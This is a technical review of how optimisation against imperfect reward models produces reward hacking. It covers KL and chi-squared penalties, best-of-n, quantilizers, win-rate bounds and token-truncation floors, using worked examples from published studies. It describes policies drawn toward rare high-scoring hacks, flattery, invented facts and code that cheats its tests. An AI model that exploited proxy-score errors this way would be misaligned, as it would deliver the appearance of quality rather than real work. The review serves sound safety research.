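Developers can rule out heavy-tailed scores by bounding the score above and below. If a score lies between 0 and 1, a policy within 0.001 nats of the base model can raise its average by at most about 0.022. The bound also caps the exponential solution's probability ratio to the base model at exp(1/λ). This cap is about 22,000 at λ = 0.1 and nearly 500 million at λ = 0.05, so it gives little protection against rare hacks. The calculation for 5.91 nats, in which a one-in-a-million hack reached 48 percent, also holds for a bounded score.

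A bounded score doesn't limit hidden harm, and it can introduce errors of its own. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, developers cut off a stock-trading system's rewards at some level, which leaves the system no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

They tested two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for the random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

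Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama, or roughly ten nats of surprisal per token. A policy that returned this sequence 1 percent of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, but its average score would rise by only about 0.026. With the same KL divergence, a policy could return only the highest-scoring 1.6 millionths of Llama's own outputs, which would raise the average score much more.

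These tests make a heavy tail unlikely in the range they covered. But a sample of 16,000 texts would miss a one-in-a-million hack 98 percent of the time. The search used only one method, on short sequences. The tests also measured the tail of the score, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues consider heavy-tailed errors more likely in future rewards that depend on real-world outcomes, such as financial returns.

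Measuring a tail is difficult even with more data. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) calculates that detecting a modest difference between two tails takes about 1,570 extreme values from each, or about 31,000 samples from each if the top 5 percent count as extreme. Zhou found an apparent difference in tail shape with 2,000 samples that almost vanished with 30,000. Toxicity scores also looked heavy-tailed when expressed as probabilities but light-tailed when expressed as log-odds. Converting between the two leaves best-of-n unchanged because the ranking stays the same, but it can greatly change the result of KL-penalized training. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable across different definitions of the tail.

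An existence proof doesn't show that training will find the bad policies. In the Pareto example, a training run would need about a trillion samples to produce one error above one million. A commenter on the forum version pointed out that outputs with scores high enough to change the policy should be easy to catch as outliers during training. The researchers accepted this and revised their claim to say that detection could be "difficult" rather than "impossible".

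Training can reach the tail, though, if each step towards it raises the score. Kwa and colleagues showed this by training Pythia 1B with an artificial heavy-tailed error in the reward that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to aim for 0.5 nats. The model first wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual, then text that was mostly "the", with proxy rewards above a billion. They note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

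Later measurements suggest that reward models can fail at the top of their range whether or not their tails are heavy. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average answer. In one of these, choosing the program that Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than drawing a single program.

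## How reward-model error turns into lost quality

The guarantee from a ratio cap starts with the base model's average hidden cost, which developers rarely know. They can more easily estimate how far a reward model's scores are from true quality on outputs of the base model, since they usually train the reward model on such outputs. Huang and colleagues therefore start from the average squared error. If U(y) is an output's proxy score and V(y) its true quality, then

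ε² = E_p0[(U(y) − V(y))²]

and ε is the root-mean-square error. Unlike hidden cost, ε also counts outputs that the proxy underrates. Suppose that scores and quality both run from 0 to 1, so that an ε of 0.01 looks very small.

### What a small average error allows

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large the average error can become under a new policy p. It states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values. The new policy's average error is the base model's average of the likelihood ratio times the error, so

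E_p|U − V| = E_p0[(p/p0) × |U − V|] ≤ √E_p0[(p/p0)²] × ε = √(1 + chi-squared) × ε

The last step holds because the squared ratio averaged over the base model's outputs equals the ratio averaged over the new policy's outputs, and both averages equal one plus the chi-squared divergence.

In the three-answer example, ε is 0.216. For the policy that always returns the good answer A, the inequality limits the average error to 0.31, and the actual error is 0.28. For the policy that always returns the hack C, the limit is 1.53 but the actual error is 0.24, because the reward model's errors are not concentrated on C.

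The policy's average error can reach this limit when the reward model's errors are concentrated in a few outputs. Suppose a reward model misjudges one in 10,000 of the base model's outputs, rating it 1 when its true quality is 0, and scores the rest correctly. Its root-mean-square error, ε, is 0.01. A policy that returns only the misjudged outputs has a chi-squared divergence of 9,999 from the base model, so the inequality limits its average error to 100 × 0.01, or 1, which is also its actual error. Developers who checked this reward model on 3,000 base outputs would have a 74 percent chance of finding no errors.

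If the ratio is capped at M, one plus the chi-squared divergence is at most M, so the average error is at most √M × ε. By Taylor's argument, the average error is also at most M times its value under the base model. Either limit can be the lower one. Under a cap of 100, for example, the first limit can be lower for one reward model and the second for another, even if both models have the same ε.

| Errors of the reward model | Average error, base model | Limit from the average | Limit from ε |
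|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on every output | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 on one output in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The inequality is useless if ε is infinite, as it is for the Pareto errors in the heavy-tailed example. A ratio cap still works there because it only requires the average error to be finite.

### Regret, coverage and a limit for every method

A search can also lose quality by missing good outputs. Regret includes both kinds of loss. It is the expected true quality of a good comparison policy minus that of the policy the search produces.

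How well a search can do depends on how often the base model already produces what the comparison policy would return. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, C*, the comparison policy's average likelihood ratio to the base model. A lower coefficient means better coverage. If 10 percent of the base model's outputs are correct and the comparison policy samples only from those, C* is 10. C* is also one plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the base model, so the proxy underrates that policy by at most √C* × ε on average.

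They prove that no method can guarantee a regret much below this amount. For any method, and any coverage level from 16 up to the highest the base model allows, some problem has a regret of at least

¼ × √C* × ε

With ε = 0.01, that is 0.025 when C* is 100 and 0.25 when C* is 10,000.

The proof uses a reward model that gives every output the same score. If the method still moves far from the base model, true quality may be lower where it moved, making the base model the better choice. If the method stays close, true quality may be higher further out, and a comparison policy could do better by moving there. The scores and ε are the same in both cases, so the method can't use them to distinguish the two.

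The limit is lower if the system may submit several answers and only the best one counts. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves a lower bound for k submitted answers in which the corresponding term shrinks with the square root of k. Its method, which combines majority voting with best-of-n, achieves the best possible rate.

### Best-of-n with too few or too many draws

For best-of-n with N draws, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret. Apart from constant factors, it is

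C* × ln(1/ε) / N + √N × ε

The part that falls with N covers the risk that none of the draws is as good as the comparison policy's outputs. The part that grows with N covers errors in the proxy. This second part follows from the change-of-measure inequality, because best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely as it is under the base model. The table uses ε = 0.01 and C* = 10 and sets the constants to one, so only its pattern is meaningful.

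| Draws (N) | Loss from missing good outputs | Loss from proxy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 10,000 draws, the possible loss is the whole quality range, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any loss. Replacing the cap with the exact likelihood ratios of best-of-n lowers the loss from proxy errors only slightly, to 0.07 at 100 draws and 0.71 at 10,000.

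For each N, Huang and colleagues construct a problem that is nearly this bad, using a rare response with a falsely high score. Their construction for 10,000 draws gives the following example, in which ε is again 0.01.

| Answer | Base probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Wrong | Just under 1 in 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hack | 1 in 20,000 | 0 | 1 |

Best-of-10,000 draws the hack 39 percent of the time and always returns it when it does, so expected quality is 0.61. With ten draws, expected quality is 0.999. The reward model is the same in both cases, so its average error on base outputs does not predict the difference.

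A developer who happened to choose ten draws would do very well here, but in other problems no choice of N works. Huang and colleagues construct such a problem from an infinite list of responses, each rarer than the last. The i-th response has probability 3/4ⁱ under the base model and 1/2ⁱ under the comparison policy. If the comparison policy follows this pattern for the first 30 responses and keeps a fixed ratio to the base model after that, its coverage coefficient is only 11, although its largest likelihood ratio is about a billion.

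If only responses far down this list are good, best-of-n with N draws can fall short of the comparison policy by about 1/N. If the reward model overrates a rare response, the loss can be about √N × ε. With ε = 0.001, both losses are about 0.01 at 100 draws, and any other N makes one of them larger. The smallest loss that best-of-n can guarantee shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the limit for all methods shrinks in proportion to ε. Reducing the reward model's error a thousandfold therefore reduces best-of-n's guaranteed loss only about a hundredfold.

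Best-of-n does better under uniform coverage, where the comparison policy's largest likelihood ratio is moderate, not just its average. The loss from missing good outputs then falls exponentially with N. If the largest ratio is 10 and ε is 0.01, 46 draws reduce this loss to about 0.01, while proxy errors can add a loss of about 0.07. With a well-chosen N, the guarantee is within a logarithmic factor of the limit that applies to all methods.

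Tasks with only right and wrong answers meet this condition if the base model is right reasonably often. A policy that samples only from the base model's correct answers multiplies the probability of each by the same number, so the average and largest ratios are equal. Huang and colleagues suggest this is why well-tuned best-of-n did about as well as their own method in their experiments, which mostly used such tasks.

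### A chi-squared penalty at sampling time

Best-of-n has a single setting, N, which controls both how many good outputs the search can find and how far it can move from the base model. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the policy that maximizes

E_p[U] − (β/2) × chi-squared

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Under this penalty, each further increase in an output's likelihood ratio costs more than the last, and the cost rises at a constant rate. The best ratio is therefore a linear function of the proxy score above some cutoff t, and zero below it:

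p(y) = p0(y) × max(0, (U(y) − t)/β)

The cutoff is the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. The method approximates this policy in four steps:

1. Draw N outputs from the base model and score them.
2. Find the cutoff at which the weights max(0, (U − t)/β) average one over these outputs.
3. Draw up to N more outputs, one at a time. Accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and return the first one accepted.
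4. If the method accepts none of them, return one further draw from the base model.

In the three-answer example, the exact policy gives these results.

| β | Cutoff | Chance of returning the hack C | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 4% | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 0.52 | 5% | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 8% | 0.86 |
| 0.001 | 0.62 | 42% | 0.69 |
| 0.0004 or less | At least 0.62 | 100% | 0.40 |

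A weak penalty still leads to the hack, but linear weights grow far more slowly than the exponential weights of a KL penalty. When scores lie between 0 and 1, no likelihood ratio exceeds 1 + 1/β. This cap is 21 at β = 0.05, compared with nearly 500 million for a KL penalty with λ = 0.05. The lower cap also makes the method practical, because the number of draws it needs grows with the largest ratio.

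The guarantee comes from adding up three gaps between the comparison policy and the chosen one. Let D be one plus the chosen policy's chi-squared divergence.

- The proxy underrates the comparison policy by at most √C* × ε.
- The comparison policy's proxy score can exceed the chosen policy's by at most (β/2) × (C* − D), because the chosen policy has the highest penalized score.
- The proxy overrates the chosen policy by at most √D × ε, which is never more than (β/2) × D + ε²/(2β).

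In the sum, the terms with D cancel. Moving further from the base model increases the possible error, but the penalty has already charged for it. What remains is

regret ≤ √C* × ε + (β/2) × C* + ε²/(2β)

With β = ε/√C*, the regret is at most 2 × √C* × ε, which is eight times the lower limit that applies to all methods. If C* is 10 and ε is 0.01, β is about 0.003 and the regret is at most 0.063. The sampling procedure comes close to the exact policy with about 1/β draws (316 here) times a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues note that a KL penalty can fail to achieve such a guarantee, whatever its strength.

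The bound doesn't get worse as N grows, because extra draws only bring the procedure closer to the same policy. Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonic. The name is slightly too strong, because quality can still fall with more draws, though not below the guaranteed level.

Setting β correctly requires both C* and ε. Developers seldom know C*, and they can easily underestimate ε, as the example of the reward model that misjudges one output in 10,000 shows. If they believe ε is 0.001 when it is 0.01, they will choose a β ten times too small. With C* at 10, the regret bound then rises from 0.063 to 0.19.

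### When the measure is a win rate

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring success as the win rate against the base model, here judged by true quality instead of proxy score. Block also co-authored the paper by Huang and colleagues.

They also replace squared error with pairwise error, which is roughly how often the proxy and true quality rank two base outputs differently. They do this because developers usually train reward models on comparisons, and best-of-n uses only the ranking. Doubling every score leaves the choice unchanged but can greatly increase the squared error. They also question whether a numerical true quality exists, since people only ever say which of two answers they prefer.

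Measured this way, best-of-n with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Let δ be the pairwise error. No method can guarantee a lower regret, apart from a constant factor, than the smallest value over all M of

M × δ + excess(M)

The excess is the amount by which the comparison policy's probability exceeds M times the base model's probability, summed over all outputs where it does. A policy with a ratio cap of M cannot reproduce this excess. Best-of-N nearly achieves this limit when N is slightly larger than the best M, but too many draws still lead to reward hacking.

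To prevent this, Sriraman and Block penalize the policy for any probability it gives an output beyond M times the base model's. Moving probability to a better output can gain at most the full range of scores, so they set the penalty high enough to outweigh any gain from exceeding this cap. The best policy therefore stays within the cap and samples from the top 1/M of base outputs by proxy score. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, although the paper doesn't cite Taylor's work. When the quantilizer works from N samples, its regret bound is the optimal bound plus 1/N, so drawing more samples doesn't worsen the bound.

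By contrast, even with the best β, the chi-squared method can do worse than the quantilizer by an arbitrarily large factor. So each method is optimal by one measure. Huang and colleagues' proofs do not carry over to win rates because they depend on a few rare outputs with large errors, which can greatly change an average but hardly affect a win rate.

The earlier quantilizer example, with its one-in-a-million catastrophes, shows how far the measures can diverge. In this version, proxy scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, each catastrophe's true quality is 1,000 points below its proxy score, and the catastrophes have the highest proxy scores.

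| Draws (n) | Chance of catastrophe | True win rate | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 90.9% | 1.53 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 99.0% | 2.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.24 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99.0% | −6.10 |

Best-of-100 and best-of-10,000 have the same win rate, but best-of-10,000 produces a hundred times as many catastrophic outputs. The win rate doesn't reflect this because it counts a catastrophic output as one lost comparison, the same as an output that loses over a slightly clumsy sentence.

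Sriraman and Block prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large. In their construction, the proxy gives the same top score to a whole region of outputs, a small part of which is worthless. The method should choose from this region but has no way to avoid the worthless part. Raising the true quality of the rest of the region increases the average loss without limit and without changing any rankings, even when the pairwise error is tiny.

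Win rate is a reasonable measure for choosing between two summaries, because a reader can prefer one but has no natural unit for how strongly. For rare catastrophes, average harm or the probability of the catastrophe is a better measure. Taylor's bound suits these measures better than the change-of-measure inequality, which uses squared error. In the table's example, the base model's average hidden harm is 0.001, so Taylor's bound limits the harm with 100 draws to 0.1, which is almost exactly the actual harm. The root-mean-square error is 1, so the change-of-measure inequality allows a loss of about 7.

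The win-rate results also extend to opponents stronger than the base model, such as a leading commercial model, but the bound grows by a factor equal to the largest likelihood ratio between the opponent and the base model. That ratio can be enormous for long answers, so the extension guarantees little in the kind of comparison used in public benchmarks.

### Choosing the penalty from the scores

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) propose choosing the penalty separately for each prompt. They compare the exponential weights of a KL penalty with linear weights, and argue that the better choice depends on how many outputs score close to the maximum. In their model, the share of base outputs that score within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ).

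| κ | Share of outputs within 0.01 of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 63% |

They call the distribution heavy-tailed when κ is large, meaning that many responses score near the maximum. A score with a maximum cannot have a heavy upper tail in the usual sense, so the theorems of Kwa and colleagues about heavy-tailed errors neither support nor contradict theirs.

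Their analysis weighs the gain in proxy score against the largest error the change-of-measure inequality allows. When κ is large, they see a high risk of reward hacking, so they recommend linear weights, which limit the error more tightly. When κ is small, high scores are rare, so they recommend exponential weights to reach them. Their method estimates κ from the highest scores in the sample, then uses a family of penalties that ranges from KL to chi-squared. They caution that the estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 draws.

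The case for linear weights at large κ is weaker than the paper's approximate formula suggests. For κ = 10 and λ = 0.1, the formula allows exponential weights to multiply ε by up to 3.5, but calculating the factor directly gives 1.11, compared with 1.02 for linear weights. Exponential weights also gain about twice as much proxy score, 0.08 against 0.04. With enough draws, exponential weights have the better bound unless ε is above roughly 0.46, which would mean a very poor reward model.

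Their linear weights also lack the cutoff that Huang and colleagues use. Without it, the weights grow at most in proportion to the score, so a mediocre output scoring 0.48 keeps at least three quarters of the weight of one scoring 0.64. In the three-answer example, such weights never raise expected quality above 0.76, while the version with a cutoff reaches 0.88. Comparing against weights without a cutoff therefore makes the chi-squared penalty look more conservative than it has to be.

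A more basic problem is that κ describes the scores, not their errors. Outputs with rare high scores may be excellent answers or hacks, and κ is the same either way. If only hacks reach those scores, following the advice to select aggressively makes hacks more common.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the method of Huang and colleagues too conservative in practice because it penalizes all departures from the base model, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. They instead train a small network on ordinary base-model responses to predict the reward model's internal features. A large prediction error suggests that a response is unfamiliar, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the response's score before choosing the best of N.

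In a simplified linear setting, best-of-n with the penalty provably beats ordinary best-of-n by a margin that grows at least as fast as √(ln N), up to a constant factor. The proof needs strong assumptions about the reward model and the prediction network. The penalty detects only unfamiliarity, so it can lower the score of an unusual but excellent answer, and it gives little protection against a hack that appears often in the responses used to train the network.

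## Cutting off unlikely tokens before the search

Truncation removes some unfamiliar responses before the search begins, whereas a penalty only lowers their scores, so the search can still return them. At each token position, truncation sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Developers mostly use it when sampling from a language model, but the same rules can also confine a search.

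Four rules are common. The last column of the table shows which tokens each rule keeps after the words "My name". It uses probabilities for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023): 0.96 for "is", 0.032 for "'s" and 0.0012 for "was".

| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Kept after "My name" |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | The k most likely | 50, most of them below 0.0005 |
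| Top-p, p = 0.95 | The smallest set of most likely tokens with a total probability of at least p | Only "is" |
| Absolute floor, 0.0003 | All with at least this probability | At least 7 |
| Relative floor, 0.1 | All at least 0.1 times as likely as the most likely token | Only "is" |

Top-k keeps the same number of tokens whether the model is sure or not. Top-p adapts the number, but Hewitt and colleagues point out that it can drop a token with a probability of 4 percent just because the tokens above it already add up to 95 percent. After the word "The", thousands of continuations are reasonable, and an absolute probability floor would have to be impractically low to keep them all. Hewitt and colleagues instead lower the floor when the model is unsure, setting it to the smaller of ε and √ε × e⁻ʰ, where h is the entropy of the next-token distribution. With ε at 0.0009 and 10,000 equally likely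 tokens, the floor drops to 0.000003.

### Why truncation helps sampling

Hewitt and colleagues propose that a language model mixes the true distribution of text with a nearly uniform one. In such a model, a token that is impossible in real text gets its probability only from the uniform part. If that part is exactly uniform, has a weight of 20 percent and covers 50,000 tokens, each impossible token has a probability of 0.000004, so any token with a higher probability is possible in real text.

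Each bad token is very unlikely, but there are many of them. If their combined probability is 1 percent at each step, a 100-token text avoids them all only 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-token text about once in 23,000. One bad token can also ruin the text after it. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a model that predicts each word from the four before it. When they mixed a uniform distribution into its predictions, the text turned into nonsense at the first word that had never followed the previous four in the training data, because the new context wasn't in the data either.

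They call the mixture an idealized assumption. They are most doubtful about one part of that assumption, that a model's estimates are more reliable when it spreads its probability over many tokens.

Finlayson and colleagues prove a similar result without assuming a mixture. Suppose the model never underestimates a token's true probability by more than a fraction s, so that a token with a true probability of 0.2 gets at least 0.2 × (1 − s). Because probabilities sum to one, any excess on one token must come from the others, which can lose at most a fraction s of their combined true probability. That combined probability is at most one, so no token can gain more than s. Keeping only tokens to which the model gives a probability above s therefore removes every token with a true probability of zero.

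The assumption is very demanding, because s is both the permitted error and the required floor. If the model can understate a token's probability by half, the floor has to be 0.5, which leaves at most one token. A floor of 0.0009, which Finlayson and colleagues used for some of their GPT-2 models, has this guarantee only if the model never understates a token's probability by more than 0.09 percent. Without an assumption about the error, they can prove only that it is at most one minus the probability of the model's least likely token. For a model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, that would mean a floor of 0.99998. The theorem explains why using a floor is sensible, but it doesn't justify the floors used in practice.

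The theorem also guarantees only that the remaining tokens have a positive true probability, meaning that somebody might write them next. Finlayson and colleagues note that the true distribution of language is hard to define, and they use internet text as a stand-in. By that standard, flattery, invented facts and code that cheats on its tests are all possible continuations. Even a floor that met the theorem's condition could leave them available, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a proxy score is accurate on the remaining tokens.

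### When bad tokens outrank good ones

A floor removes tokens from the bottom of the ranking, so it works poorly if the ranking is wrong. After the word "Taylor", GPT-2 gives "Swift" a probability of 0.43. The fragment "Sw" gets 0.0022, more than the surnames "Hanson" and "Hicks" at 0.0017, so any floor that removes "Sw" also removes both names.

Finlayson and colleagues trace part of this problem to the model's last layer. The largest GPT-2 model computes the scores of 50,257 tokens from only 1,600 numbers, so it can't set every token's probability independently. "Sw" probably ranks high because its internal representation resembles that of "Swift".

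Their alternative keeps a token only if it has some probability under every true distribution that would have led a well-trained model to the same output. In a toy example with three tokens, the model's probabilities are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, and it may understate a token's probability by a factor of up to 1.9. The method rejects the first token and keeps the third, although the model rates the first about twice as likely. An ordinary probability floor based on the same permitted error would be 0.47 and would keep only the second.

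Human raters only slightly preferred the new method's texts to those of the matching entropy-dependent floor, by 43 to 38 percent at a loose setting and by 48 to 47 percent at a strict one. The method assumes that training has brought the model to the best output its last layer allows.

### A score that prefers absurd tokens

Unlikely tokens matter more in a search than in sampling. A sampler picks an absurd token only as often as the model's probabilities dictate, while a search picks it whenever it has the highest score. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Contrastive Decoding*, which generates text by comparing a large language model with a small one. Small models repeat themselves and lose the thread more often, so the method looks for text that the large model finds much likelier than the small one does. A token's score is

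ln p_large − ln p_small

In one example, the correct continuation was the year "1961", to which the large model gave a probability of 0.1. The token "NetMessage" made no sense there, and its probability was 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one. But "NetMessage" got the highest score of all tokens because its probability was about 37,500 times higher under the large model than under the small one. "1961" would have matched that score only if the small model had given it a probability below 0.000003.

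The score is unreliable for tokens that almost never appear in the training text. Such a token adds almost nothing to the training loss, whether a model gives it a probability of three in a billion or eight in a hundred trillion. Training therefore does little to make either model's probability accurate, and the score magnifies the difference between the two.

Li and colleagues therefore allow only tokens that are at least 0.1 times as likely as the large model's first choice. They call this rule a plausibility constraint. The table shows what happened when they removed it in tests with the largest and smallest GPT-2 models.

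| Measure | With the floor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to human text (MAUVE, at most 1) | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Coherence with the prompt | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Perplexity (lower means more predictable text) | 18 | 200,000 |
| Diversity (1 means no repeated phrases) | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Without the floor, the diversity measure reached its maximum because the gibberish never repeated itself.

The floor also overrides the score when the large model gives one token a very high probability. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is close to zero and many bad tokens score higher. But if the most likely token has a probability above 10/11, or about 91 percent, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the floor leaves only one choice and the score has no effect.

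With the floor in place, human raters judged the method's texts more coherent than top-p samples 2.6 times as often as the reverse. But the floor can't correct a score that misranks likely tokens. Li and colleagues also tried the method on summarization, where a small model's most likely output is already good. Penalizing resemblance to that output gave worse summaries than ignoring the small model.

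### Actions missing from the data

A similar failure had already appeared in research on robots and games. In batch reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed record of past actions. It estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward likely to follow, and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) show in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that these estimates can be arbitrarily wrong for actions missing from the record. The errors can go either way, but choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates. The agent can't discover these errors during training because it can't try the actions it chooses.

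In one of their tests, two agents learned to control a simulated hopping robot from identical data. One agent's actions produced the data, and the other only learned from it. The second agent did much worse in every trial. When the data came from an expert, an agent trained with the standard method soon chose actions that the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

Their solution, batch-constrained Q-learning, trains a model to imitate the recorded actions. It draws candidate actions from this model, adjusts them slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. In their experiments, the agent matched or beat the policy that generated the data on every task.

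They also prove a guarantee for a simplified version in environments without randomness. One recorded attempt in such an environment shows exactly what an action does, so a policy that takes only recorded actions can be evaluated without error. The best such policy does at least as well as the one that produced the data, from any recorded starting point. In a random environment, one attempt doesn't show how often an action fails, and an exact evaluation may need infinitely many attempts.

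*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) replaced the candidates with a relative floor for games with a short list of possible actions. The agent could take an action only if it was more than 0.3 times as likely in the data as the most common one. They tested this on nine Atari games, using ten million recorded steps from a partly trained agent that often acted at random. The floor beat every other method in all nine games. One of those methods, which used a KL penalty, often started well and then failed as its value estimates diverged.

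In most games, though, the method only matched the partly trained agent playing without its random moves. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that it is closer to "robust imitation" than real learning from the record. It is still useful because it recovered good play from noisy data.

The recorded rewards in these experiments were the ones the researchers wanted the agent to maximize. The constraint prevents errors about actions missing from the data, but it can't correct a wrong reward for an action that is in the data. If some human players in Carey's pinball data had scored by trapping the ball between the bumpers, a batch-constrained agent could have learned to do the same.

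### Training with a truncated vocabulary

A floor can also apply while a text generator is learning. Martin, Quispe and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning*. Their generator is given an image and an answer, such as a picture of a cat and the word "Black", and must write a matching question. A separate model answers the question, and the generator receives a reward if that answer is right. The generator starts untrained, and at each step a language model restricts it to words whose probability under that language model is above an absolute floor.

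The table shows how often the answering model's first choice was the intended answer.

| Training method | Simple scenes, 86 words | Photographs, 14,810 words |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 17% | 1% |
| KL penalty, general language model | 17% | 1% |
| KL penalty, model of the task's questions | 14% | 11% |
| Floor, general language model | 48% | 34% |
| Floor, model of the task's questions | 56% | 35% |
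| Imitating human questions, then reinforcement learning | 44% | 41% |

The network learned with the floor but not with a KL penalty. The comparison is biased toward the floor, though, because preference training with a KL penalty normally starts from the base model rather than an untrained network.

Questions that produced the right answer were not always good. For the black cat, the generator that used the general language model to cut off unlikely tokens got the right answer by asking, "What color can these cats look like in real life?" Each word plausibly follows the ones before it, but few people would ask the question. Human raters found this generator's questions less suited to the image and answer than those of generators that had first imitated human questions. On the simple scenes, its questions about the same picture were nearly identical.

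What counted as plausible depended heavily on the choice of base model. On the simple scenes, the questions written with the general model's floor had a perplexity of 3 under that model, but about 1,000 under the model of the task's own questions.

Martin and colleagues also tried to train a generator that would work without the floor after training. This nearly worked on the simple scenes. On the photographs, the success rate fell from 35 to 7 percent, and the generator gave only 8 percent of its probability to words the floor would have allowed. A developer who relies on a floor during training may therefore have to keep using it afterwards.

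Recent work also uses truncation in training large reasoning models, but for a different purpose. Developers usually generate text with fast software and compute the training updates with more precise software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same model. In *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that this mismatch mostly affects rare tokens. If rounding changes each token's raw score by at most r, the logarithm of a token's probability p changes by at most about 2r(1 − p). This limit is about 0.02r for a token with a probability of 0.99 and nearly 2r for a very rare one.

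They address this with a relative floor of e⁻¹³, or about 0.000002. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. Ordinary training collapsed early, while training with the floor stayed stable. With the floor and another correction combined, the model scored 27 percent higher than the ordinary run's best result.

They prove that the floor changes the expected reward by at most the product of the maximum reward, the number of tokens, and the largest probability removed at any step. Answers in their experiments could be up to 16,384 tokens long, and at that length the bound is informative only if no step removes more than about 0.00006 of the probability. They report that in nearly all contexts the floor removes almost no probability.

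*Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a commentary on a Chinese open-weight model, describes a related technique. When the developers sample answers with top-p or top-k, they apply the same cut-offs during the training update, so both steps are limited to the same tokens.

Neither technique keeps the model close to its starting point, because the cut-offs come from the model being trained and change along with it. A token that is initially 10,000 times less likely than the most likely token is still above the floor of e⁻¹³, and training can gradually make it the most likely one. To limit reward hacking, developers would need to take the floor from a fixed base model, as Martin and colleagues did.

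### From allowed tokens to whole texts

All these rules filter one token at a time, so allowed tokens can still form a text that the base model would almost never write. How unlikely the text gets depends on whether the system samples from the allowed tokens or searches among them.

Top-p sampling limits how much more likely a text can become than under the base model. NVIDIA recommends a top-p of 0.95 for DeepSeek-V3.2. At that setting, the tokens kept at each step hold at least 95 percent of the probability, so rescaling makes each one at most 1/0.95 times as likely. A 100-token text can therefore become at most 1/0.95¹⁰⁰, or 169, times as likely. By Taylor's argument for quantilizers, its expected hidden cost is at most 169 times the base model's, the same limit as for best-of-169. If the system draws 16 such texts and returns the best, the limit is 16 × 169, or 2,704. For 1,000-token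 texts, the limit is about 2 × 10²² even if the system draws only one.

The other rules don't fix how much probability remains, so they have no such cap. After "The", GPT-2's most likely next token has a probability of only 1.3 percent, and the top 50 together have at most about 35 percent. Top-k with k = 50 would make each of those 50 tokens almost three times as likely in a single step.

A search can increase the probability of a text far more, because it can choose the same unlikely but allowed token every time. If a token has a base probability of 0.05, always choosing it makes it 20 times as likely. Over 100 such steps, the text becomes 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, times as likely.

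Suppose the base model starts one sentence in ten with a compliment to the reader, whatever came before. A 20-sentence answer contains two compliments on average. If each compliment raises the proxy score slightly, a search among allowed tokens can produce an answer in which all 20 sentences start with one. The base model would produce such an answer once in 10²⁰ answers. Under a likelihood-ratio cap of 1,000 on whole answers, the optimized policy could produce one at most once in 10¹⁷.

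Real models take the earlier text into account, which can make the problem worse. After many repetitions of "The feeling!", GPT-2 gives "The" a probability of 0.95 as the next token, and in the test by Finlayson and colleagues, top-p removed every alternative. Top-p selects tokens by how likely they are given the text so far, even if that text is already strange, so truncation may prevent the model from leaving an odd passage once a search has produced one.

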